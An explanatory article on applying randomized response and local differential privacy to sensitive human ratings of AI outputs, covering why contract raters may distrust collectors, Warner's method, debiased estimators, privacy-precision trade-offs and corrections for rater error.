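# Randomized response for sensitive human feedback on AI outputs: can preference rates be recovered from raters who distrust the collector?

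## Why raters may distrust the people who collect their ratings

Randomized response is a survey method for questions that people may be unwilling to answer truthfully. Each respondent randomly sends either the true answer or a different one, with probabilities fixed in advance. Nobody can then hold a single answer against the person who sent it, but a researcher can estimate how common the true answer is in the group. The method could in principle help people who rate AI outputs, since some ratings are sensitive and some raters have reason to distrust whoever receives their ratings.

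### How people rate AI outputs

In a pairwise comparison, the rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes a data worker in India who did this with answers from two different models. With a thumbs up or thumbs down, the rater judges one answer alone, and with a scale, the rater grades a quality such as accuracy, say from 1 to 7. Some raters also write out their reasons. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarize what they think the user wants, and then rate and criticize a set of ChatGPT's replies.

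Many raters are paid contractors like these. The privacy group noyb says that Outlier, a platform run by the US company Scale AI, has more than 900,000 freelancers, and it lists Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government among Scale's customers. Ordinary users also give ratings when they click thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's reply, and researchers hire people from survey panels such as Prolific.

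The *collector* is whoever receives the ratings: an AI developer, a data-labelling company or a researcher. Often there are several, and the rater may not know them all. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA, part of the Communications Workers of America) and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents named 28 vendors as their employers. One vendor, GlobalLogic, hires some of its workers through at least seven staffing firms, and some of those workers are on Google projects. They may have to decide whether to trust the staffing firm, GlobalLogic and Google.

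Developers use ratings to choose between versions of a product. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google search results for the vendor Telus, told the union's researchers that Google runs one search through two versions of its algorithm and shows raters the results side by side. Developers also use ratings to train AI systems, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fit a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to score outputs, and then adjust the AI system to produce outputs with high scores. Distorted ratings can therefore distort the system's behaviour. If raters who prefer answer B choose A out of caution, the reward model will score answers like A too highly, and users will see more of them.

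### When a rating is sensitive

Most ratings reveal very little about the rater. Hardly any employer would care which of two ways to sort a list in Python a contractor finds clearer. But suppose that 10,000 raters compare answers A and B to a prompt on a divisive political question, and 30 per cent of them truly prefer B but fear being linked to that choice. Work of roughly this kind exists. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive* reports on Brazilians who checked facts for Meta, through the vendor Appen, in posts and advertisements, many of them about politics.

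Ratings can reveal a rater's religion or health in the same way. A choice between two answers on whether scripture permits divorce hints at the rater's faith. A thumbs down on advice about antidepressants hints at the rater's health, especially if an accompanying comment corrects the list of side effects from experience.

Employees who test their own company's model have a further reason to distrust the collector, because it also pays their salary. Someone who keeps preferring a competitor's answers is in effect criticizing their employer's product. The employer may also be monitoring more than the ratings. RTÉ reports that Meta began installing software on its US staff's laptops that captures mouse movements, keystrokes and periodic screenshots, and that staff cannot refuse it. Several employees called it "dystopian" in internal messages.

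A single choice reveals little about a rater, who may pick B because it is shorter. But a contractor may rate hundreds of pairs under one account, and a consistent lean across them is much harder to explain by something like length. Even if the collector never infers anything from that pattern, a rater who expects it to has a motive to misreport their preferences.

### What raters have to go on

According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), the group filed five complaints against Scale AI on 27 October 2026 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It filed two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. noyb alleges that Outlier, Scale AI's training platform, tracks its workers invasively and makes them pass biometric identity checks before they can earn money. EconoTimes'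 *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) cites a recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic from May 2026, with connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies. The French complaint alleges that one of those companies, Fullstory, logged cursor movements and keyboard input.

These are allegations, and no regulator has ruled on them. Scale told Reuters on 28 October that they were "unfounded and inaccurate". The company said it discloses its practices, requires consent, and uses its tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect clients' confidential material and pay people accurately. It also said it does not sell contributors' personal data or use it to train customers' models.

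A cautious rater need not wait for the regulators, because Outlier's own published terms disclose some of the monitoring. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reviews those terms. On monitored projects, the platform can take a screenshot about once a minute, which may include other tabs and private notifications. Scale says it deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. Automated checks on the captures can lead Scale to suspend an account or withhold pay. Contributors who refuse the monitoring can stay on the platform, but they cannot do paid sessions on projects that require it. The notice states that the legal basis for the screen monitoring is "legitimate interests" and not consent, which is in some tension with the company's public reply.

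For a rater choosing between outputs A and B, these terms matter more than the disputed trackers because an image of the screen can show the rating itself. The complaints about trackers, identity checks and unanswered requests for personal data relate to ratings only indirectly.

Raters also have their income to protect. A worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they had earned roughly $20 to $30 on Outlier when the platform suspended their account for an unspecified policy breach and paid them nothing. This is one person's account; Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. In the United States, AWU-CWA and TechEquity kept most of their respondents anonymous to protect them from retaliation for speaking out, and their report describes non-disclosure agreements as a further restraint. The union recruited through social media and workers' networks, which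 probably drew in people with grievances, so its percentages describe the respondents, not American data workers in general. The 54% who said they were concerned about surveillance were referring to AI's effects on society, not monitoring of their own work. Tech Policy Press reports that Scale's general response to criticism of such work is that contributors get flexible earning opportunities and choose when and how much they work.

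Users have different reasons for distrust. The contractors Cox describes do not see usernames, but they may see a whole conversation, sometimes with a summary of what the same user has asked before and where that person may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they told it secret. OpenAI says it filters out personal information before contractors read conversations, but acknowledges that the filter makes mistakes. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. OpenAI says users can choose in their settings whether their chats help improve ChatGPT, but a court can limit any such promise. When OpenAI made this statement, a court order was forcing it to retain users' chats, against the company's own stated privacy standards.

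The evidence above shows that raters have reasonable grounds for distrust, but it doesn't show that they misreport their preferences. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) found, from interviews and Reddit posts, that workers under surveillance push back in small ways, including with technical tricks, and a false rating is about the easiest way for a rater to do that.

### Bias, variance and three kinds of bad data

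The collector wants to know the *preference rate*, the share of a defined group of raters who truly prefer one output over another. In the example, the group is the 10,000 raters and the preference rate for B is 30%. A rater truly prefers B if she would pick it when she had time to read both answers and did not fear that anyone could trace the choice to her.

The collector never observes this rate directly, so it has to estimate it from the ratings it receives. Statisticians call a rule for doing this an *estimator*. The simplest one takes the share of received ratings that favour B.

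Now imagine repeating the whole collection many times under the same conditions. The estimates will scatter, and *variance* measures how widely: it is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own mean. *Bias* is the gap between that mean and the true rate. An estimator is *unbiased* if the gap is zero, so that single estimates miss but the misses cancel out over many repetitions. With π for the true rate, π̂ for the estimate and E for the average over repetitions:

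- bias = E[π̂] − π
- variance = E[(π̂ − E[π̂])²]

Collecting more ratings reduces the variance but not this kind of bias. Suppose 30% of the 10,000 raters prefer B, and the collector asks only 100 of them, drawn at random, who all answer truthfully. The estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points, so most such polls would land between 25% and 35%. Now suppose the collector asks all 10,000, and a third of those who prefer B say A because they are afraid. The estimate is 20%, and it would be 20% again if the same people gave the same answers in a second poll. The smaller poll would usually be more accurate. Randomized response therefore adds variance on purpose, in the hope that raters who feel safe will stop biasing the estimate.

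That hope concerns fear, which is only one reason ratings go wrong. A rater makes an *honest error* when they prefer B but send A by mistake, or the reverse. Haste and poor instructions can cause such errors. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training, and more than half of those who work to an estimated time per task felt that it is often too short to do the task accurately.

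A *withheld answer* is one that the rater has but does not send. Users lose nothing by withholding an answer, since they don't have to rate outputs. A contractor who skips a task may lose the fee, and 86% of the union's respondents worry about meeting their financial responsibilities. A contractor with that worry may find it safer to send a *false answer*, knowingly choosing A while preferring B.

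The table applies each problem separately to the 10,000 raters. The rates of error, silence and lying are invented for illustration.

| What happens | Ratings for A | Ratings for B | No rating | B's share of ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers truthfully | 7,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 30% |
| Honest error: one rater in ten on each side clicks the wrong answer | 6,600 | 3,400 | 0 | 34% |
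| Withheld answers: a third of those who prefer B skip the task | 7,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 22.2% |
| False answers: a third of those who prefer B choose A | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 20% |

Accidental errors shift the result in the opposite direction from fear. More raters prefer A than B, so B gains 700 mistaken clicks and loses only 300. Errors made at the same rate on both sides always pull a share towards 50%, whereas silence and lies reduce the share of whichever answer people are afraid to give.

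The collector sees only counts, not the first column of that table. A file with 8,000 ratings for A and 2,000 for B could come from truthful, careful raters of whom 20% prefer B, or from the frightened group in the last row, where the true rate is 30%. It could also come from honest raters of whom 12.5% prefer B, if one in ten clicked the wrong answer. In that case, 1,125 of the 1,250 who prefer B would click B correctly, and 875 of the others would click it by accident. A larger file with the same proportions would fit all three explanations equally well. Withheld answers leave a visible gap, but the gap does not show which answers the missing raters would have given.

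The collector needs information beyond the ratings themselves to tell these explanations apart. Randomized response provides some of it, because the collector knows how often chance changed an answer and can correct the total accordingly. Honest slips also change answers more or less at random, so a similar correction might remove their effect. Raters who trust the protection may also no longer have a reason to stay silent or lie. It remains an open question whether one correction can handle slips, silence and lies.

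## How randomized response works and how the rate is recovered

### Warner's spinner

Stanley Warner proposed the method in 1965, in *Randomized Response*, as a way to question people who would otherwise refuse to answer or lie. He reasoned that people may be more willing to cooperate if their answers are only probably true, because they then reveal less to the interviewer.

Warner's procedure used a spinner. With the 10,000 raters from the earlier example, 30% of whom prefer B, it would run as follows:

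1. The collector gives every rater an identical spinner, which stops on the letter B with probability p and on A with probability 1 − p. Let p be 0.75.
2. The rater spins it out of the collector's sight.
3. The rater says "yes" if the spinner stopped on the answer they prefer, and "no" otherwise. They don't say which letter came up.

A rater who prefers B says yes 75% of the time, and a rater who prefers A says yes 25% of the time. A yes is therefore weak evidence that the rater prefers B, and a rater who says yes can plausibly deny preferring B.

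Warner also described a version that is easier to implement in software. The spinner points to "true" or "false", and the respondent makes a statement of that kind. A rater who prefers B sends "B" with probability p and "A" with probability 1 − p. Warner showed that the statistics are the same for both versions, though he thought respondents might experience them quite differently. He also pointed out that a p of 0.2 is as informative as a p of 0.8, since with only two possible answers, reversing every answer turns one case into the other. It is therefore enough to consider values of p above one half.

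### Forced answers and unrelated questions

In a later design, called *forced response*, chance decides whether the respondent answers truthfully or gives a prescribed answer. For example, a rater could toss a fair coin twice and send their true answer if the first toss is heads. Otherwise, they send B if the second toss is heads and A if it is tails. A rater who prefers B sends B with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = 0.75, and one who prefers A sends B with probability ½ × ½ = 0.25.

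In an *unrelated-question* design, the rater answers one of two questions picked at random, one of which is harmless. Half the time the question is "Do you prefer B?" and half the time it is "Was your mother born on an odd-numbered day?" About half of all people can truthfully say yes to the second, so the chance of a yes is again about 0.75 for a rater who prefers B and about 0.25 for one who doesn't.

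These designs are mathematically equivalent to Warner's. The collector receives one of two messages, so each design is fully described by the probability that someone who prefers B sends a "B" (or a yes) and the probability that someone who prefers A sends the same message. Holohan, Leith and Mason (2016), in *Optimal Differentially Private Mechanisms for Randomised Response*, write every yes/no design as a two-by-two table of such probabilities. Two designs with the same table produce any given set of responses with the same probability, whatever the true rate is. They therefore have the same accuracy and privacy, even if respondents find one easier to follow or trust.

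The chance that a true yes is flipped to a no need not equal the chance that a true no is flipped to a yes. DRZE's *Randomized response*, a page from a German bioethics centre, describes a doping survey that used the birth month of each participant's mother instead of a coin. Participants whose mothers were born between January and April had to say yes whether or not they had doped. If a third of mothers were born in those months, a third of the clean participants say yes along with everyone who has doped. A no therefore shows that the participant is clean, although a yes does not prove doping. Any fact can replace the coin if the researchers know how common it is and cannot look it up for a given person.

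### How much one message gives away

Computer scientists now measure this protection with *local differential privacy*. As Kairouz, Bonawitz and Ramage (2016), in *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy*, define it, a procedure is ε-locally differentially private if, for every message y and every pair of true answers x and x′,

P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′)

No message is more than e^ε times as likely under one true answer as under another. "Local" means the noise is added before the message leaves the rater. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the collector does with the message, so it suits raters who distrust the collector.

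For the coin, ε follows directly from p. A rater who prefers B sends "B" with probability p, and a rater who prefers A sends it with probability 1 − p. The ratio is p/(1 − p) in one direction and (1 − p)/p in the other. The message "A" gives the same two ratios. As p is above one half, p/(1 − p) is the larger one, and the condition holds as long as e^ε is at least that large. The smallest ε that the coin guarantees is therefore

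ε = ln(p/(1 − p)), or, turned round, p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

*Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) applies the same coin to preference labels, which record a person's choice between two options. With p = 0.75, ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. At p = 0.5, ε is zero and the messages carry no information. As p approaches 1, ε grows without limit.

ε limits how much one message can change the collector's odds that a rater prefers B. The message can multiply or divide those odds by at most e^ε, which is 3 here. Before any message arrives, the odds are 3 to 7. A "B" raises them to 9 to 7, a probability of 56%, and an "A" lowers them to 1 to 7, or 12.5%. The final probability also depends on what else the collector knows. If the collector already had other reasons to think it 80% likely that the rater prefers B, a "B" would raise that to 92%.

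When the flipping probabilities are unequal, each message has its own ratio, and ε is the logarithm of the larger one. Han and Hashimoto (2026) give this general formula in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, which adapts randomized response to estimate what share of a set of texts carries an AI model's watermark. In the doping survey, a yes is three times as likely from someone who has doped as from someone who hasn't, so if only that ratio counted, ε would be ln 3. But someone who has doped and follows the instructions never says no, so the ratio for a no is infinite and the design has no finite ε.

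### From noisy messages back to the rate

With π again for the true preference rate, write λ for the share of "B" messages that the collector should expect. Those messages come from raters who prefer B and whose answers the coin left alone, and from raters who prefer A and whose answers it flipped:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π) = (2p − 1)π + (1 − p)

In the example, the 3,000 raters who prefer B send about 2,250 Bs, and the 7,000 who prefer A send about 1,750. The collector receives about 4,000 Bs, so λ is 0.40. Treating λ as the share of raters who prefer B would overstate that share by ten percentage points.

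Since the collector knows p, it can solve the equation for π and put in the share it actually observed, λ̂:

π̂ = (λ̂ − (1 − p))/(2p − 1)

This is the *debiased estimator*. It subtracts the share of B answers expected if nobody preferred B, then divides by 2p − 1, the factor by which the coin shrinks the difference in answers between raters who prefer B and those who don't. For p = 0.75, the estimate is 2λ̂ − 0.5, so 4,000 B answers give 30%, and 4,060 would give 31.2%.

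The estimator is unbiased. Over many repetitions λ̂ averages λ, and because π̂ is a linear function of λ̂, π̂ averages π. This holds under three conditions. First, the collector must know p. If worn spinners stop on B only 70% of the time while the collector assumes 75%, λ is 0.42 and the estimate averages 34% instead of the true 30%. Second, raters must show full *compliance*, meaning that each one applies the randomization to their true answer and reports the result. Third, everyone must answer, because otherwise the formula recovers the rate only among those who did.

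As with direct ratings, the counts alone cannot show whether these conditions hold, because the collector observes one share and solves for one unknown.

The variance takes two steps. Each message is either B or not, so if the messages are independent, the variance of their average is λ(1 − λ)/n. Dividing a quantity by 2p − 1 divides its variance by (2p − 1)², hence

Var(π̂) = λ(1 − λ)/(n(2p − 1)²)

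For the 10,000 raters, the variance of the estimate is 0.4 × 0.6/(10,000 × 0.25) = 0.000096. Its square root, the *standard error*, is 0.0098, or about one percentage point. If everyone answered a direct question truthfully, the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7/10,000) = 0.0046.

Warner also split the variance into the part due to sampling and the part due to the spinner. In the present notation:

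Var(π̂) = π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p)/(n(2p − 1)²)

Sampling contributes 0.000021 to the variance and the coin contributes 0.000075, so most of the uncertainty comes from the coin. The sampling part applies only if the 10,000 raters are a random draw from a much larger group with the same 30% preference for B. If they are the whole group of interest, a truthful direct poll has no sampling error, and randomized response has a standard error of 0.0087 from the coin alone. The comparisons that follow assume a random draw.

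### The price in raters

To match the precision of a truthful direct poll, the collector needs more raters. The factor is the ratio of the two variances:

1 + p(1 − p)/((2p − 1)² π(1 − π))

Pastore and Gastpar (2018), in *Locally Differentially-Private Randomized Response for Discrete Distribution Learning*, use the same kind of ratio as a rule of thumb for how much larger a private sample has to be. For a true rate of 30% it gives:

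| ε | p | Collector's 30% suspicion after a "B" | Standard error with 10,000 raters | Raters needed for each truthful direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.0051 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.0063 | 1.9 |
| ln 3 ≈ 1.1 | 0.75 | 56% | 0.0098 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 41% | 0.0203 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 32% | 0.1001 | 477 |

When ε is small, halving it roughly quadruples the variance added by the coin. At ε = 0.1, the collector learns almost nothing about a rater from a "B", but even 10,000 raters give a standard error of ten points, which is too large for most comparisons of two outputs. At ε = 3, the poll is nearly as precise as a direct one, but there is a 90% chance that the true answer of a rater who sends "B" is B. A collector with a few thousand raters will probably have to choose an ε from the middle of the table.

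The factor also depends on the true rate. At p = 0.75 and a true rate of 50%, it is exactly 4. Warner gives this case, in which a standard error of five points requires about 400 people instead of 100. At a true rate of 5%, the factor is nearly 17. The coin adds the same amount of noise at every rate, whereas a truthful direct poll becomes more precise as the rate approaches zero. Randomized response therefore requires the largest proportional increase in sample size for rare preferences, which may well be the ones people are most afraid to admit.

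All of this assumes that people would answer a direct question truthfully, in which case randomization would be unnecessary. Warner thought it more pertinent to compare the method with a direct survey in which some people lie. He compared the two by *mean square error*, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. In one of his cases, 1,000 people are split 60% to 40% between two groups, and a tenth of the smaller group lies when asked directly. The randomized survey's mean square error is 3.41 times that of the direct survey at p = 0.6, but 0.21 times at p = 0.9.

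Randomized response also does much better in the same comparison for the 10,000 raters. If a third of those who prefer B would choose A in a direct poll, that poll is off by ten points, while randomized response at p = 0.75 has a typical error of one point. The two methods are equally accurate when only about 3% of those who prefer B would lie if asked directly. With 1,000 raters, that figure rises to about 9%, because the coin adds more error in a smaller sample. Warner's comparison and this one both assume that everyone is honest once the coin protects them. Warner regarded the truth of that assumption as a question for experiments.

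### Whether another design could be more precise

Kairouz and colleagues proved that, for a yes/no answer, no other design with the same ε has a lower worst-case expected loss than Warner's coin. This holds for every privacy level, every true rate and every loss function (the rule that scores how bad an error is). Their proof uses the fact that any other design with the same guarantee is equivalent to running Warner's coin and then scrambling its output further, which cannot improve the estimate.

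Holohan and colleagues reached the same design by minimizing the estimator's variance. Raising either group's chance of sending its true answer always reduces the variance, so the best design raises both chances as far as the privacy condition allows. The condition's two limits meet where each group sends its true answer with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

Both results assume that A and B need equal protection, but in the example the raters fear being linked only to B. *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that when one of two answers is not sensitive, the optimal method is a variant of randomized response by the statistician Naurang Singh Mangat. Everyone who prefers B sends "B", and those who prefer A send "B" with probability e^(−ε) and "A" otherwise. At ε = ln 3 that probability is a third, which gives the same table as in the doping survey. A "B" still raises the probability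 the collector assigns to the rater preferring B from 30% to 56%, as with Warner's coin. But the standard error falls to 0.0075, and the collector needs 2.7 raters instead of 4.6 to match the precision of one truthful direct answer.

That is a considerable saving, but it requires raters who prefer B to send the feared answer every time, whereas with Warner's coin a quarter of them would send "A". An "A" also reveals with certainty that the rater prefers A, which is a problem if that preference ever becomes the risky one. A collector using this design would therefore need to be very sure which answer people fear.

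Minimizing variance can also produce designs that a frightened rater should not accept. Holohan and colleagues studied a relaxed guarantee that lets the probabilities exceed the usual limit by a small amount, δ. For rare traits, the best design under that guarantee can have people without the trait always deny it and people with the trait admit it with probability δ. If "B" is the sensitive answer, anyone who reports "B" under this design has then revealed a true preference for B. Raters should therefore check that δ is zero when they are promised a given ε.

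### Scales and longer lists of options

The coin extends to any number of options, k. The rater's true answer goes out with probability

e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1)

and each of the other options with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). With k = 2 this is Warner's coin again. To estimate the share of raters who truly chose some option, the collector takes that option's share of the messages, subtracts q, and divides by p − q, where p is the probability of keeping an answer and q the probability of switching to one particular other option.

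On a scale from 1 to 5 at ε = ln 3, randomized response keeps a rating with probability 3/7, or 43%, and changes it to each of the other four with probability 1/7. When the true ratings are spread evenly over k options, the number of raters needed to match one truthful direct answer is ((e^ε + k − 1)/(e^ε − 1))², by the formula of Kairouz and colleagues. That is about 12 raters for five options and 4 for two. A collector who only wants to know how many raters would give a 4 or a 5 should therefore ask that as a yes-or-no question and use the two-option version.

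The mean rating can also be recovered. In this example, a true mean of 4.0 produces messages that average about 3.29, because the noise pulls the average towards the middle of the scale. Multiplying that average by 3.5 and subtracting 7.5 recovers the 4.0.

This version ignores the order of the scale, so a 5 turns into a 1 as often as into a 4. *Two Differentially Private Rating Collection Mechanisms for Recommender Systems* (2016) uses it for one-to-five-star ratings and treats "no rating" as a sixth option, so the collector cannot be certain whether someone rated the item. A designer who wants small changes to be more common than large ones can use a different table of flipping probabilities. Pastore and Gastpar treat the general case, in which the collector recovers the true shares by multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the table. This works for any table that has an inverse,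 though ε and the variance depend on the table.

Warner had suggested another method for five classes, which asks a separate yes/no question about each class and randomizes every answer. This is less precise under the same total privacy guarantee. Changing a rating from 2 to 5 changes two of the five answers, so each answer can use only half of ε. For an option with a true share of 20% at ε = ln 3, randomizing the five answers adds about 80% more variance than randomizing the single five-way rating does. *Frequency Estimation under Local Differential Privacy* (2021) found the same pattern in tests with 100,000 people at ε = 3. Randomizing a single answer gave much lower variance on very short lists of options, but encodings built from many randomized yes/no answers became more precise at around 64 options.

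Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response*, prefer the single coin whenever the number of options, k, is below 3e^ε + 2. Five options always meet this condition, and seven do if ε is above about 0.51. The paper describes the single coin as optimal among all locally private designs in that range, which is too strong. Wang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation with Consistency*, describe a rival design in which each person sends a random set of options that is more likely to include the true one than any other. With sets of two out of five at ε = 0.5, this design's noise variance for an option with a 20% share is about a sixth lower than the single coin's. At ε = ln 3, the single coin is slightly better. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*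 (2014), which measures how much information the messages preserve, likewise finds the single coin best at large ε and a design with only two possible messages best at small ε. The single coin is therefore a sound choice for a five-point scale at moderate privacy, but it is not the best at every ε.

### Estimates below zero or above one

The debiased estimator can return impossible values. At p = 0.75 it is 2λ̂ − 0.5, which is negative when fewer than a quarter of the messages are Bs and above 1 when more than three quarters are. This almost never happens with 10,000 raters and a true rate of 30%. But if there are 1,000 raters and only 1% prefer B, the collector should expect 255 Bs, and about 35% of the time it will receive fewer than 250 and get a negative estimate.

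The estimated rate can fall below zero. Warner mentioned this possibility in a footnote and called it remote in large samples. Pinzón and colleagues find that it happens about half the time for an option whose true rate is close to zero, however many people take part. Both are right, because the risk depends on the true rate. For any fixed rate above zero, a large enough sample makes a negative estimate unlikely. At a rate of exactly zero, the estimates scatter around zero, so about half are negative at any sample size. A study with a long list of options or many small groups of raters will nearly always include some rates close enough to zero for this to matter.

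A collector can eliminate impossible estimates by *clipping* them, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. This moves each impossible estimate closer to the true rate and leaves the others unchanged, so no estimate becomes less accurate. But Wang and colleagues prove that setting negative estimates to zero introduces a positive bias, since it reduces errors on the low side and leaves those on the high side. In the example with 1,000 raters and a true rate of 1%, the clipped estimates average about 1.7%. Averaging them over hundreds of similar prompts doesn't remove this bias, whereas the unclipped estimates would average out to 1%.

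No other repair avoids this bias. Pinzón and colleagues explain that when the true rate is 0 or 1, an unbiased estimator must sometimes land above it and sometimes below. Any rule that allows only possible values moves the impossible estimates into the valid range, which shifts the average. With more than two options, the repairs differ in how they distribute the bias. One sets negative shares to zero and rescales the rest, another takes the nearest valid set of shares, and a third takes the set that makes the observed messages most likely, for which Pinzón and colleagues give an exact formula. In their simulations, which used at least 50 options, rescaling did best when choices were spread evenly, and the nearest valid set did best when most people chose the same few options. The third method always came in between. For a choice between A and B, all three are equivalent to clipping.

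A collector can keep both the raw estimates, for averages and comparisons, and the clipped ones, for display. Keeping both doesn't weaken the raters' privacy, because local differential privacy still holds after any later calculation on the messages. *Data Analytics with Differential Privacy* (Digalakis, 2023) presents this theorem for differential privacy in general.

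## Rater error and withheld answers

The debiased estimator corrects only for the coin's flips, so it recovers the share of Bs among raters' answers before those flips. That share can differ from the preference rate even when raters trust the coin completely, because some may mistakenly pick the wrong option or not answer.

### Error as a second coin

Suppose each rater makes an honest error with probability e, whichever answer they prefer, and then obeys the coin. A rater who prefers B feeds "B" into the coin with probability 1 − e, and one who prefers A does so with probability e. The share of Bs going into the coin is

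μ = e + (1 − 2e)π

This is the coin's own equation with 1 − e in place of p. Honest error therefore acts as a second coin, tossed before the first, but the collector does not know its bias. Each coin shrinks the difference in answers between the two groups of raters, and the two shrinkage factors multiply:

λ = ½ + (2p − 1)(1 − 2e)(π − ½)

With the same 10,000 raters, p = 0.75 and e = 0.15, the 3,000 who prefer B enter 2,550 Bs, and the 7,000 who prefer A enter another 1,050 by mistake, for a total of 3,600. After randomization, the collector receives about 4,300 Bs, and the usual estimator gives 0.36 instead of 0.30. A larger sample doesn't remove this error, because the estimate converges to 0.36.

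A collector who knows e can undo the second coin as well:

π̂ = (μ̂ − e)/(1 − 2e)

Here μ̂ is the usual estimate, so the correction gives (0.36 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.30. A wrong value of e gives a wrong answer:

| Error rate the collector assumes | Estimated preference rate for B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 36% |
| 5% | 34.4% |
| 15% (correct) | 30% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 30% | 15% |
| 36% | 0% |

Overestimating e by ten points is worse here than ignoring error altogether. Even when e is known exactly, the correction raises the standard error from 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points.

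Errors also make each message less revealing. At e = 0.15, a "B" is about 2.1 times as likely from a rater who prefers B as from one who prefers A, compared with 3 times without errors. The collector should not count this as protection, because a careful rater gets none of it.

### Measuring the error rate

The collector can estimate e by mixing in pairs with a known right answer, such as one reply that names the correct capital of France and one that doesn't, and measuring the share of wrong choices. Raters can answer these openly, without the coin, because the answers aren't sensitive. The collector needs a fair number of these checks, because in the example every point of error in e moves the corrected rate by nearly 0.6 points. Uncertainty about e alone adds a standard error of about two points to the preference rate with 100 checks, and about 0.6 points with 1,000.

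The other way is to show a rater the same pair twice. If the two errors are independent and the preference has not changed, the ratings disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The expected share of disagreements is d = 2e(1 − e), so

e = (1 − √(1 − 2d))/2

An error rate of 15% would make 25.5% of repeats disagree.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test of this kind. Participants compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. Ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. If all the others were reversals, e is 20%, though some may have been ties, which the scale allowed. Choices held in 73.9% of pairs where the rater had first called one answer "much better", which implies an e of about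 15%, and in 58.6% of pairs where the first verdict was "slightly better", which implies 29%.

Seventy-five repeats are too few to estimate e precisely. Even if we treat the repeats as independent, the 95% interval for agreement runs from about 57% to 79%, so e could be anything from 12% to 31%. For the 36% in the example, an e of 12% gives a preference rate of 32%, and an e of 31% gives 13%.

Raters should toss the coin again for each repeat of a sensitive pair. At p = 0.75, the coin alone makes 37.5% of repeated messages disagree, and an error rate of 15% raises this only to 44%, so the collector needs many repeats to detect the difference. Each repeat also gives the collector a second message about the same preference, which weakens the rater's privacy.

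### When one error rate is not enough

The gap between 15% and 29% shows that errors depend on the item. Items with known answers tend to be easy. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people score the similarity of two AI responses from 1 to 5 and included some pairs of identical responses. In one round, 15 of 16 judgements of such pairs were a 5. These pairs are a good test of attention, but weak evidence of the error rate on two long answers about abortion law. If raters err 5% of the time on the checks and 15% of the time on the political pair, a correction based on the checks only brings 36% down to 34.4%.

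Raters who prefer one output may also make more errors than those who prefer the other. Suppose 30% of raters prefer B, and they choose A by mistake 25% of the time, while those who prefer A choose B by mistake only 5% of the time, perhaps because A comes first on the screen and looks more polished. The share of B answers before randomization is then 26%. Correcting for the average error rate of 15% lowers the estimate to 15.7%, much further from the true 30%. Known-answer items can reveal the imbalance if the right answer sometimes resembles A and sometimes resembles B. Repeated items give only the overall rate of disagreement, so they cannot separate the two error rates.

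Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half. Excluding highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, this one-sided pattern is a reason to doubt that errors simply pull every rate towards 50%.

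Different raters can also make the same mistake. *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (Schwartz, 2026) relays a 404 Media report that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Raters who consult similar AI tools would often make the same errors, and their agreement would look like accuracy. In *TaP* (2025), AI models judging pairs of responses agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, while people agreed nearly 80% of the time.

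### Disagreement that isn't error

Many studies measure agreement between different raters instead of repeating items. Agreement between raters is a poor guide to e when people have different preferences. In the example, two randomly drawn raters who never make mistakes agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) and disagree 42% of the time. If the collector assumes that one answer is correct and attributes all disagreement to error, the repeat formula gives e = 30%. The corrected preference rate for B is then zero. The same happens with any split, because the calculation counts the minority's preferences as errors.

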